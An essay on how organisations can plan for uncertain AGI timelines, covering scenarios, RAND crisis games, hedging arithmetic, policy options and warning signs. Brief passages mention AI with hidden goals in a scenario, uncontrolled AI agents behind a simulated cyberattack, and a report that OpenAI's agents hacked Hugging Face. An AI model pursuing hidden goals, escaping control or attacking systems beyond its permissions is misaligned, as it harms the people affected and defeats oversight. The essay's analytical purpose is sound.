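Some of the story's predictions for 2026 can already be compared with events. In the story, AI assistants make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 per cent faster in early 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, which is a slightly different measure but suggests an effect at least that large. The story also predicts turmoil in the job market for junior programmers in late 2026, which fits the reported loss of entry-level jobs and the fall in computing enrolment. Its stock market rises by 30 per cent during the year, whereas the Nasdaq was only a few per cent higher after the autumn sell-off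 than in January.

*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate about technology and less accurate about its consequences, as were Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions. Its boldest claims are about 2027 and later, and accuracy about 2026 is only weak evidence for them.

Vivid details make a story more convincing, but each one makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 per cent.

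The title also caused confusion, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in each of 2029 and 2030, and the rest in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030, so a planner who took the title's 2027 as the median would be three years early.

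The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since written a story about what should happen. In *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, humanity delays superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence that targets computing power. GO-Science would call this backcasting, in which planners choose the future they want and work backwards to find the steps that lead to it.

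An organisation with no influence over superpowers can still learn from *AI 2040*. AI progress slows in two of GO-Science's scenarios, but never because governments agree to stop it. A ministry counting on large savings from better AI after 2030 should know what it would do if a treaty delayed that AI by ten years.

AI progress can also slow because customers are slow to adopt it. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario in which firms take years to customise AI, check its security and train their staff. Investors lose patience and stop funding enormous training facilities. In Slow Burn, by contrast, progress slows because of shortages of chips and data and the limits of current designs. The two slowdowns would look different from outside, since slow adoption would affect sales before test scores.

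### Rehearsing a scenario

Managers can agree with everything in a scenario without noticing that nobody in their organisation would know what to do if it happened. Playing it out as a game can show them this in an afternoon. RAND has run a series of such games, called Infinite Potential, about the "day after" AGI. RAND reasons that governments probably won't settle AI policy in advance and will make much of it during crises, so they should practise.

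*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes games that take two hours and need no preparation. A facilitator leads 10 to 16 players through a crisis in two turns, and notetakers record what the players wanted to know, what capabilities they lacked, and which "playbooks" (response plans written in advance) they wished they had. The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council in some games and draw on their own experience in others.

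One scenario, which RAND ran four times, opens with an enormous cyberattack from an unknown source. In the second turn, set about a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. During the first turn, players who suspected China wanted responses that were incompatible with those favoured by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. The players lacked a fast way to analyse AI systems and trace the attack. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for infrastructure, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down.

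*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the series, covers 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. Players from government, business and civil society played one of two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" or "Business and Civil Society". In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. Shenk and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the US government now has.

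That is useful evidence about the tools, because officials and executives know what their own organisations can do, and different people saw the same gaps across 26 games. But repeating the game doesn't make the disruption any more likely, because RAND wrote the crisis into the scenario. Players who discuss mass job losses are partly responding to what the facilitator has told them.

The games also move much faster than real governments. Players can agree in twenty minutes on emergency payments to displaced workers, while a real government might need a year to pass the law and change its computer systems. Players also don't risk losing an election or their budget. An organisation that runs its own version can correct some of this by giving every decision its real lead time. If players in a hospital's game decide to replace a supplier, the facilitator tells them that procurement takes fourteen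 months and starts the next turn with the old supplier still in place.

Small organisations can learn from simple questions. In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research. They suggest that smaller users of AI begin by naming an executive responsible for it, listing where they use it, and making sure staff can override it when the consequences are serious. If a hospital can't list where it uses AI during a game, it has found a gap that it can close within weeks.

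### Whether AGI scenarios spread hype

Professional scenario writers disagree about how much attention to give AGI. RAND and the AI Futures Project write scenarios centered on it. GO-Science tells policymakers not to "over-fixate on the threshold of 'AGI'", because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before reaching it.

Some critics go further and argue that AGI scenarios do harm. They use the term "deep hype" for exaggeration that lasts for years because its promises are always too far off to check. They argue that official scenarios make AI companies' promises look like neutral expertise, so investors put in more money, governments hesitate to regulate, and the companies get closer to building what the scenarios described. Sarma and colleagues also recognise that forecasts can shape outcomes. The companies do have a voice in the process, as GO-Science thanks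 a senior Google DeepMind scientist for advice or peer review, alongside many academics and policy researchers.

The strength of this objection depends on who reads the scenario. A hospital that rehearses Take-Off does nothing to bring AGI closer, but a defence ministry that rehearses it might speed up AGI development. In Take-Off, even a small lead in AI could leave a rival defenceless, and officials who believe that will want to race. The ministry should rehearse what happens when both sides race, as well as what happens when it falls behind.

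Hospitals and councils are more likely to be harmed by salespeople. A supplier can point to a government scenario in which everyone uses AI by 2030 and press for a long contract now. Including a slow scenario gives the buyer some protection, because the buyer then has to consider that the product might disappoint. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to their own story. An organisation could similarly ask its most sceptical employee to write one of its scenarios.

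Rehearsal can teach people to resist hype. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, in which a US company claims to have built AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. China has meanwhile announced a $200 billion programme to build it within twelve months, according to a summary by RAND's Richard Girven. The players have to decide how much to believe before they decide what to do. If planners refused to write scenarios about AGI, officials would first face such a claim when a real company made it.

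### Common faults

Many organisations treat the middle scenario as their forecast. One sign of this is that every budget table uses one scenario's figures and the others appear only in an annex. GO-Science's set partly guards against this because its middle path contains two scenarios with opposite effects on jobs. A finance team can still choose Augmented Growth and ignore the other, so its managers could require it to cost every large commitment under both.

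Workshop participants often argue about whether the extreme scenario, Take-Off, could happen, and then leave the plan unchanged. GO-Science asks readers to suspend disbelief, but a facilitator may need to enforce this by banning any discussion of likelihood for the first half-hour. It also helps to rehearse a small part of the scenario. A council can't do much about an AI with hidden goals, but it can find out whether it could pay its staff for a month without its network.

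Planners also tend to assume that their own institution will stay the same. They describe a world in which large companies run with hardly any staff, then ask how "the department" would respond, imagining it with its current staff and budget. In Transformation Economy, cheap legal drafting and expert advice overwhelm institutions. A complaints office might receive ten times as many complaints, written by AI, while falling tax revenue cut its budget. For each scenario, planners should write down who works for the organisation, who pays for it, and which of its jobs someone else now does. If none of the scenarios leaves the organisation smaller, merged or abolished, its planners probably haven't taken them seriously.

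Scenarios can also go out of date before anyone uses them. GO-Science wrote its first set for a summit and published it about seventeen months after the event, although officials could use it internally in the meantime. An organisation would do better to circulate a rough draft within weeks and rewrite it every year.

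## Choosing actions that hold up with or without AGI

A hospital can rehearse both the Slow Burn and Take-Off scenarios, but it has only one budget. Some purchases would serve it well in both, while others would help in one and be disastrous in the other, so it needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

### Three options in two futures

Suppose an organisation faces two possible futures, an ordinary one and one in which AGI causes a planning break. It can carry on as it is. It can hedge, which means paying a little now for something that saves a lot if the break comes. Or it can rebuild itself around AGI immediately. These invented figures show what each option is worth, in millions of pounds, and the average when the chance of a break is 2, 8 or 40 per cent:

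| Option | Ordinary future | Break | Average at 2% | Average at 8% | Average at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −300 | 92 | 68 | −60 |
| Hedge | 90 | −50 | 87 | 79 | 34 |
| Rebuild | 40 | 50 | 40 | 41 | 44 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If p is the chance of a break, the expected values are

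carry on = 100 − 400p
hedge = 90 − 140p
rebuild = 40 + 10p.

Hedging beats carrying on when 260p is more than 10, which means that p, the chance of a break, is above about 4 per cent. Rebuilding beats hedging only when 150p is more than 50, which means that p is above 33 per cent. A planner who puts the chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 30 per cent should therefore both hedge. They can still disagree about AGI as long as they agree that the chance is between 4 and 33 per cent.

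That range depends on the hedge being cheap and effective. If it cost 30 in the ordinary future instead of 10, it would be the best option only between about 11 and 23 per cent. The rule also treats a loss of 300 as three times as bad as a loss of 100. If losing 300 would close the organisation for good, its managers might count it as a loss of 1,000. Hedging would then beat carrying on once the chance was just over 1 per cent.

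Planners who distrust all probabilities sometimes minimise the largest regret instead. Regret is the gap between an option's value and that of the best option in the same future. Carrying on has a regret of 0 in the ordinary future and 350 in a break. The hedge has regrets of 10 and 100, and rebuilding has 60 and 0. Rebuilding has the smallest maximum regret, so these planners would choose it even if everyone agreed that the chance of a break was 1 per cent. Choosing the option with the best worst case also leads to rebuilding.

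Minimising regret makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the odds, or who mostly fears being blamed afterwards. Oddly, though, adding an option that nobody wants can change the rule's choice between two others. For example, a fourth option might be a gamble that pays 160 in the ordinary future and loses 2,000 in a break. At an 8 per cent chance of a break, the gamble is worse on average than the other three options. But it raises the best possible payoff in the ordinary future, so the regret of rebuilding there grows from 60 to 120. The hedge's largest regret is still 100, so the rule now picks the hedge instead of rebuilding.

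The evidence on AGI is poor but not worthless, so expected value is the better guide, as long as planners use it to find how likely AGI must be to change their choice, and not to defend one precise probability.

### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

Two futures are too few for most real decisions, because a break with past trends can come early or late and affect some costs more than others. Robust decision making is a method for considering many futures at once. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

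The method starts from a plan, as assumption-based planning does. Analysts run the plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and mark the runs in which it fails. They then look for simple conditions the failures share, add something to the plan that might prevent the failures, and run it again. They wait until the end, when the answer could affect a choice, to ask how likely the conditions are. RAND applied the method to a southern California water agency's plan and found that it did badly mainly in runs where the climate became much drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground.

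A small version needs only a spreadsheet. Suppose a hospital can buy medical transcription for ten years at £2 million a year, or sign a series of two-year contracts at £2.3 million a year. If prices never fall, the short contracts cost £23 million in total and the long one £20 million. But if AI cuts the market price, the hospital can switch when a short contract ends:

| Market price after AI cuts it | The long contract is the worse choice if the price falls within |
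|---|---|
| £1.9 million a year | 2 years |
| £1.5 million a year | 6 years |
| £0.5 million a year | 8 years |

The hospital can now ask whether AI might cut the price of transcription by a quarter within six years, which is much easier to judge than when AGI will arrive. Since AI already does this kind of work, the short contracts look well worth an extra £3 million.

The search finds only failures that the model can represent. A spreadsheet of prices won't show that the supplier's AI could leak patients' records. Planners should therefore take some assumptions from scenarios and from people outside the team.

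Most organisations can hedge many of their ordinary decisions in this way:

| Decision | Carry on | Hedge | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices for caseworkers | buy a building for 30 years | lease one, with a right to leave every three years | close the offices |
| Computer security | keep the present system | add offline backups and practise working without the network | replace every system at once |
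| Graduate recruits | hire the same number for the same work | hire the same number and train them for several kinds of work | stop hiring |
| Buying AI | sign for ten years with one supplier | sign for two years and keep the data in a form that other suppliers can use | build an AI system in-house |
| University computing places | put up a specialised building | put up teaching rooms that any subject can use | close the department |

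The options in the last column are hard to undo. If an organisation stops hiring graduates in 2027 and AI disappoints, it will be short of experienced staff in 2035 and won't be able to hire people with eight years of experience quickly.

### Economic policies for several futures

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI. Both economists work at Google DeepMind, and the essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute, a platform whose essays don't represent Google's official view. They consider how well each policy would strengthen people's agency and democracy, protect their welfare, and stay useful across different scenarios, and how feasible it would be.

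Durability, or usefulness across scenarios, matters most to a planner who can't tell which scenario is coming. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes a modest case, in which AI raises American unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030, and an extreme case, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Retraining is a sensible policy, but it isn't durable. In the modest case, an accountant who loses a job can learn another office job, but in the extreme case AI may be taking over that job too.

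Google DeepMind's research paper *Economic Policy for AGI*, which has the same title as the essay, assesses 24 policies across futures ranging from a mild shock to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. The recommendation is only as reliable as the assessment behind it, which was done by an automated system of several software agents.

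A negative income tax pays people whose earnings are low. Suppose the government guarantees everyone £10,000 a year and withdraws 40p for each pound earned. Someone who earns £15,000 receives £4,000, and payments stop at £25,000. If a million people on £30,000 lose their jobs, the scheme pays them a total of £10 billion a year, and nobody has to prove that AI was responsible or wait for a new law.

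That makes the payments durable, but the scheme also needs funding that survives a fall in wages, such as a tax on profits or land. In an ordinary future, paying low earners would still cost money every year, so the scheme is a hedge only if voters would want to support them anyway.

Dynan and colleagues also conclude that policies that hold up across different scenarios would be especially valuable. In their mildest scenario, AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, American federal debt is 39 percentage points of GDP below the official projection of 175 per cent. They warn that this gain may be partly illusory, because most of it comes from letting public spending fall behind the growth of the economy. In their harshest scenario, 6 per cent of workers are no longer working and all the extra income goes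 to the owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. If a government cut taxes in expectation of the mildest scenario, it would have less money to help people in the harshest one.

### Unequal costs and uncertain timing

People often argue for early preparation by saying that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the results could include safety failures and dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will only have developed some technical expertise and testing capacity early, and it can use those anyway.

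But too much preparation can do harm that is harder to see. Rules written too soon can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back AI that defends computer networks, and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. In the payoff example, suppose these harms raised the cost of the hedge from 10 to 60. Hedging would then beat carrying on only if the chance of a break were above 19 per cent, and rebuilding would beat hedging at any probability. The argument from unequal costs is therefore sound only for preparations whose full costs are low.

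Sarma and colleagues separate policies that make sense on any AGI timeline from those that depend on a particular one. The first group includes government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, the tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination. The second group needs regular reassessment. It includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to workers, which assumes that AGI is distant or that its effects will be gradual.

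Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible AGI timelines. In labour policy, a finance ministry can wait until statisticians observe job losses before spending money on displaced workers, but the system for paying them must already exist. Expanding unemployment insurance or making benefits portable between jobs takes years of legislation and administration, so that work has to start before the losses appear.

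Their recommendation to keep supporting American AI research whatever the timeline, partly to keep the country competitive, is less robust than they suggest. If the main danger is AI that people can't control, faster research could bring a break with past trends sooner and make its effects worse. Their advice on expertise and testing is more robust, since a government would want to understand AI whether it meant to speed up or slow down its development.

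### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much slower transformation than most people who worry about AGI, but they recommend some of the same preparations. In "AI as Normal Technology", they argue for resilience, which means acting in advance so that society can limit the damage when harm occurs. Their suggestions include technical expertise in government, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools that help defenders find weaknesses in software.

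They prefer this to non-proliferation, the policy of confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They think restrictions would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one of a handful of AI systems could affect everyone who relied on it. Resilience also doesn't require predicting which attack will come. A council that can pay its staff for a month without its network can do so after an AI-powered attack, an ordinary criminal one or a flood.

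Resilience works best where people can recover. In the payoff example, it reduces a loss from 300 to 50. It does much less against a harm that ends an institution or kills millions of people, because nobody can repair the damage and learn from it. The disagreement about AGI still affects some choices, such as whether developers should publish a model that anyone can download. Defenders everywhere could use the model, but nobody could recall it if it turned out to help people make biological weapons. Someone who expects AI to develop like a normal technology will mostly see the benefit to defenders, while someone who expects rapid jumps in capability may want developers to wait. Backups, incident reports and trained staff are worth having on either view.

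### What can wait for better AI

If AI becomes very capable, it may be able to solve some of today's problems more cheaply in a few years. A hospital that needs to redesign its appointment system by 2032 could reasonably wait until 2030 to start. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine how far this reasoning goes. They reject the common view that everything depends on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and that aligned superintelligence would deal with the rest.

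Their case for early action amounts to a test with three questions. The answer "yes" to any of them is a reason not to wait:

| Question | Example of a reason to act early |
|---|---|
| Will the problem arise before helpful AI does? | criminals use AI to attack a hospital in 2027 |
| Will the opportunity to solve it disappear? | a new data centre takes years to plan and build, or the first court ruling on AI sets a precedent |
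| Would acting now change when AI can help, how well it helps or whom it helps? | a ministry's rules forbid staff to use the AI that could advise them |

An opportunity to cooperate can disappear once people learn which side they are on. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of leading in AI, and the leader will gain 100 while the other gains nothing. An agreement to split the gains equally guarantees each country 50, which both may prefer to the gamble. Once one country knows it is ahead, it has little reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse give agreements to share power after AGI as an example of what people can achieve only before AGI arrives.

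They propose several other early steps. Governments can spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no small group controls them. Officials can remove rules that make it needlessly hard to use advanced AI in government. Researchers can build AI tools for forecasting and negotiation before a crisis makes them necessary, and start work on legal questions that take a long time to settle, such as the rights of digital minds or property in space. Few organisations have any say over property in space, but nearly all can make sure their own rules and records don't prevent them from using better AI later.

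Planners who leave a task to future AI are betting that the AI will be trustworthy, that their organisation will have access to it, and that staff will have time to act on its advice. All three assumptions fail for Britain in Take-Off, where the best AI pursues hidden goals, the public gets it many months late, and events move quickly. Planners should therefore add these assumptions to their audit and keep a way of doing any essential task without AI.

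### Plans for leaders who aren't ready

Some of the most useful preparations are politically impossible today. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes that analysts prepare detailed alternatives to the race for military advantage in AI, ready for when "mounting pressures crack the previous consensus". He doesn't ask governments to abandon the race now.

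Drexler argues that no country in an AI race can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. As the risks grow, leaders may look for a way out. By then, AI could help design and build defensive systems on a large scale, along with ways for each side to check what the other is doing. Leaders could turn to these options quickly only if someone had already worked out the details. Drexler wants technical and institutional analysis, study of how each country's view of its interests might change, and conversations with influential thinkers in rival countries.

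The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point about domestic policy. He wrote in 1982 that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". One of his own ideas was the negative income tax, which he had included in a book published twenty years earlier.

Drexler is less convincing on why leaders would choose cooperation. Pressure might just as easily push them to race harder, and supporters of racing can prepare plans too. He concedes that a country confident of winning might provoke its rival into striking first. Even so, written plans take so little work that they are worth preparing even if they have only a modest chance of success. An official whose minister has no interest in AGI can spend two weeks drafting an emergency law on benefits or a procedure for replacing a failed AI supplier. If the minister's view changes after a bad month, the department won't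 have to start from nothing.

### Whether any plan would matter after AGI

One objection is that AGI would change the world so thoroughly that earlier plans would be worthless. Vinge's claim about an unknowable future suggests this, as does Shenk and colleagues' warning that AGI could outpace every tool the US government has.

However, that warning is about the tools that exist now, and is a reason to make better ones. People still need hospitals, wages and electricity even in Take-Off, so the objection is also wrong to assume that every break is total.

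The payoff example shows how rarely a hedge would have to help for the objection to succeed. Suppose the hedge saves 250 in some breaks, as before, and in the rest nothing the organisation did makes any difference. If the chance of a break is 20 per cent, the hedge is still worth buying as long as it helps in at least 16 per cent of breaks. If the chance is 10 per cent, it must help in at least 36 per cent. The objection therefore has some force against expensive hedges and for people who think a break is unlikely. It has almost none against cheap hedges, or against protection from the attacks and price changes that would come before AGI.

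### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, any expense can look worthwhile. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for governments, comes close to saying so when it argues that if governments accept that transformative AI may arrive soon, "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" will be worth the cost. Sarma and colleagues warn against using unequal costs to justify almost any expense. The first proposals in *Radical Optionality* are moderate, such as requiring AI companies to report information to governments, but the principle would justify far stronger measures.

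Suppose a catastrophe would cost £2 trillion, and a £100 million programme would lower its probability by one in 10,000. The programme appears to be worth £200 million. But nobody can measure such a small change, and the programme might do harm, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. If there is a 51 per cent chance that the programme lowers the risk by one in 10,000 and a 49 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, its expected value is only £4 million.

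The objection holds for actions that have a tiny effect in an uncertain direction. It doesn't apply to the hedge in the payoff example, which needs only a 4 per cent chance and a loss of ordinary size to be worthwhile. Planners can guard against the problem by capping the loss in their calculations at something their organisation could actually suffer, such as closure, and checking whether the action still looks worthwhile. They should also be able to explain step by step how the action would help.

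### Money for needs that are certain

The most practical objection is that patients are waiting now. Suppose a hospital spends £500,000 a year on offline backups and exercises, and a hip operation costs £10,000. The same money would pay for 50 hip operations a year.

Many preparations for AGI also meet present needs. If the hospital has a 5 per cent chance each year of a cyberattack that costs £12 million, and the backups halve the damage, the backups save an average of £300,000 a year whether or not AGI arrives. The possibility of AGI has to justify only the remaining £200,000 of their cost, or 20 operations. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* makes a similar case for labour policy, arguing that uncertainty about job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

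Some hedges need little or no money at the start, such as leasing instead of buying. But an organisation that gives up 10 per cent of the value of every project loses a lot in total, so it should hedge first where the most money depends on a vulnerable assumption. Cost remains a strong objection to anything that is useful only if AGI arrives, unless it is very cheap.

### The actions that survive

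Five kinds of action pass all these tests in most organisations, although the last is mainly for governments:

| Kind of action | Use without AGI | Use in a break |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against harms that already happen, such as tested backups | limits damage from ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts | limits damage from more frequent and skilful attacks |
| Commitments that the organisation can leave, such as short contracts and leases | lets it change suppliers or move | stops it paying old prices for work that AI does cheaply |
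| Staff who can test AI systems and judge suppliers' claims | prevents bad purchases | shows which work the organisation can safely hand over |
| Written plans and draft laws | speeds up the response to other emergencies | saves months when leaders change their minds |
| Benefit systems that can quickly pay many more people | helps in an ordinary recession | supports people whom AI displaces |

Each of these actions has a direct and visible effect, so none relies on a tiny change in the odds of catastrophe. They are also useful if AGI breaks only some past trends, which is more likely than a break that makes all plans irrelevant. A large fund reserved for AGI alone fails the test of present needs. Rebuilding the whole organisation also fails it, unless managers can defend a probability well above the example's one in three, because their payoff estimates will also be rough. A software firm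 might be able to defend such a probability for its programming department, but a builder of care homes could not.

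## Choosing warning signs and tying actions to them

Some preparations, such as tested backups and short contracts, are worth paying for now. Others make sense only if AGI becomes much more likely than it looks today. An organisation shouldn't stop hiring graduates on an 8 per cent chance of a break with past trends, but it might on a 60 per cent chance. For each action that can wait, planners can set a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets off the action. It is hard to find a trigger that gives enough time to act and is a reliable sign of the change planners are watching for.

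### What makes a warning sign useful

A useful warning sign changes before the harm occurs, is hard to manipulate, is visible from outside the AI companies, and would change a decision. Few measures have all four qualities. The unemployment rate is public and hard to fake, but it rises only after people have lost their jobs.

The amount of work AI agents do is a possible warning sign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents among the company's research staff were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The figure rose early and fast, but OpenAI could raise it by leaving more agents running, whether or not they achieved anything, and outsiders can't check it.

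An organisation can often get a better warning sign by testing AI on its own work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could not yet automate Epoch. An insurer could set aside 20 old claims and test the best available model on them every three months. AI developers can't train on claims they have never seen, and a rising score would give the insurer some warning before competitors cut their prices.

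Small tests are noisy, though. A model that can handle half of all claims will usually get between 6 and 14 of the 20 right, so the insurer should wait for two high scores in a row before doing anything expensive. It should also decide beforehand how it would respond to a high score, and it can skip the test if no score would change its plans.

### How much AI research AI does

The main candidate for a warning sign of general AI progress is the share of AI research that AI does. If AI is going to speed up its own development, this share should rise before models start improving much faster, and well before the job market changes. Sarma and colleagues consider it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who expect AGI to be distant should revise their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

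Whether that has happened depends on the measure. The Anthropic figures below come from Chan and colleagues, and the Google DeepMind figure comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code that AI wrote, at Anthropic | over 80 per cent, May 2026 | yes |
| Research tasks of two to four hours that AI completed unaided, at OpenAI | 46 per cent, October 2026 | almost |
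| Research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, at Anthropic | 26 per cent, August 2026 | no |
| Code changes that needed no human steering or contribution, at Google DeepMind | about 12 per cent, October 2026 | no |

All four are changing. OpenAI's figure was 23 per cent in March, so at the same pace it would pass 50 per cent in about December. Anthropic's rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent.

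OpenAI's average also combines very uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. In September OpenAI reported that staff had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed.

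Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. This result is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI counted tasks while Google DeepMind measured overall progress.

Suppose tasks of two to four hours take up 30 per cent of researchers' time, and AI completes 46 per cent of them. That frees about 14 per cent of their time. If they spend a third of this checking the AI's work, they save about 9 per cent of their time overall, which makes research about 10 per cent faster. A change that small would be hard to see in a capability index. It could also disappear if researchers had to wait for chips, or if the remaining problems were harder than the ones they had solved.

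A few weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because AI could contribute a great deal to steady progress without making it any faster. But a planner who heard only one of them would have got a very different impression from a planner who heard only the other.

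Measuring the acceleration directly is better, but this is hard even with access to a company's data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, but the figure drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). A planner could reasonably treat this as evidence that a feedback loop has started, but not as a measurement of how strong it is.

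### Milestones and red lines

Single milestones are easier to watch for than shares. Field and colleagues (March 2026) asked AI researchers which events would greatly change their view of how soon AI could automate AI research. The table also includes the two thresholds that Sarma and colleagues propose.

| Milestone | Who suggested it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | a researcher at a leading AI company | nearly, with METR's figure at 27 hours |
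| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | a professor in China | probably |
| AI invents a better training method and shows that it works on a large model | a PhD student | hard to tell from outside |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | a researcher at a nonprofit | no, with Anthropic's engineers reporting a fourfold gain |
| Companies keep their most advanced systems for internal use | a forecasting researcher | partly, with staff at two companies debating it |
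| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks | Sarma and colleagues | not yet, but a two-week project is due in about May 2027 at the current pace |
| AI substantially automates over half of AI research | Sarma and colleagues | depends on the measure |

In 2025, the researcher who suggested the 40-hour milestone thought AI might reach it after another five doublings of about four months each, in spring 2027. At the pace METR currently measures, AI will reach it a few months sooner.

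Some interviewees would pay more attention to one convincing demonstration, such as an AI that trains a small language model almost without help, even if it can't do so reliably. This could give an earlier warning than waiting for reliable performance, but a company can present the best of hundreds of attempts. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though they add that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

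The interviewees disagreed about whether to turn such milestones into red lines, limits that should set off a big response from governments or AI developers. One problem is that more precise lines match the danger less closely. It is easy to check whether a program has 10,000 correct lines of code, but one could exist without an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but people would argue about whether it had happened. Interviewees also doubted that governments could verify compliance. They worried that a red line drawn too early would block useful research and one drawn too late would be useless. Several preferred mandatory reporting.

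A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a good argument for ordinary organisations to use them. A hospital's trigger binds only the hospital, so it doesn't need international verification, and the first action it requires can be as modest as opening a tender.

The test of whether institutions adapt in time is one of five that Makrehchi offers for telling a break from continuity. By December 2026 the five gave mixed results:

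| Test | A sign of continuity | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | simple trends still predict AI performance | points to a break, since AI time horizons have outrun their old trend |
| Self-improvement | AI doesn't improve its own training without human oversight | continuity, since people still direct the research at OpenAI |
| Governance | audits and incident reports reduce harm | unclear, since OpenAI tightened its controls only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face |
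| Resources | computing power, energy and data still limit progress | continuity, since companies still compete for chips |
| Absorption | jobs, schools and law adapt within years | continuity so far |

The tests have no numerical thresholds, so two careful people could score them differently. They would make a good agenda for a yearly meeting but poor triggers for action. Three of them could also keep indicating continuity until shortly before a break, because AI could depend on human direction and scarce chips, and leave most jobs unaffected, until the month it stopped needing that direction.

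### Allowing for false alarms

Even a good warning sign will often be wrong if the event it warns of is unlikely. Suppose a ministry puts the chance of a planning break by 2036 at 10 per cent. It picks a sign that would appear by 2028 in 80 per cent of the cases in which a break is coming, and in 20 per cent of the cases in which it isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 lead to a break, and the sign appears in 80 of them. The other 900 don't, but the sign appears in 180 of those too. So if the ministry sees the sign, the chance of a break is

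80 / (80 + 180) = 31 per cent.

Seeing the sign triples the probability, but more than two-thirds of such alarms would be false. If the sign doesn't appear by 2028, the probability falls to 20 in 740, or about 3 per cent.

Whether a 31 per cent chance of a break justifies an action depends on what the action costs and how much it would save. An action that costs £1 million and would save £5 million in a break is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 20 per cent, so the alarm is enough to justify it. If the same action would save only £2 million, the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent, so it should wait for more evidence.

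The ministry could therefore respond to the alarm by starting the tender for a faster payments system, refusing to sign any more ten-year leases, and training some staff for new roles. It can stop or reverse all of these if the alarm proves false. It shouldn't close offices or cancel a year's recruitment, because it would regret doing so about two times in three.

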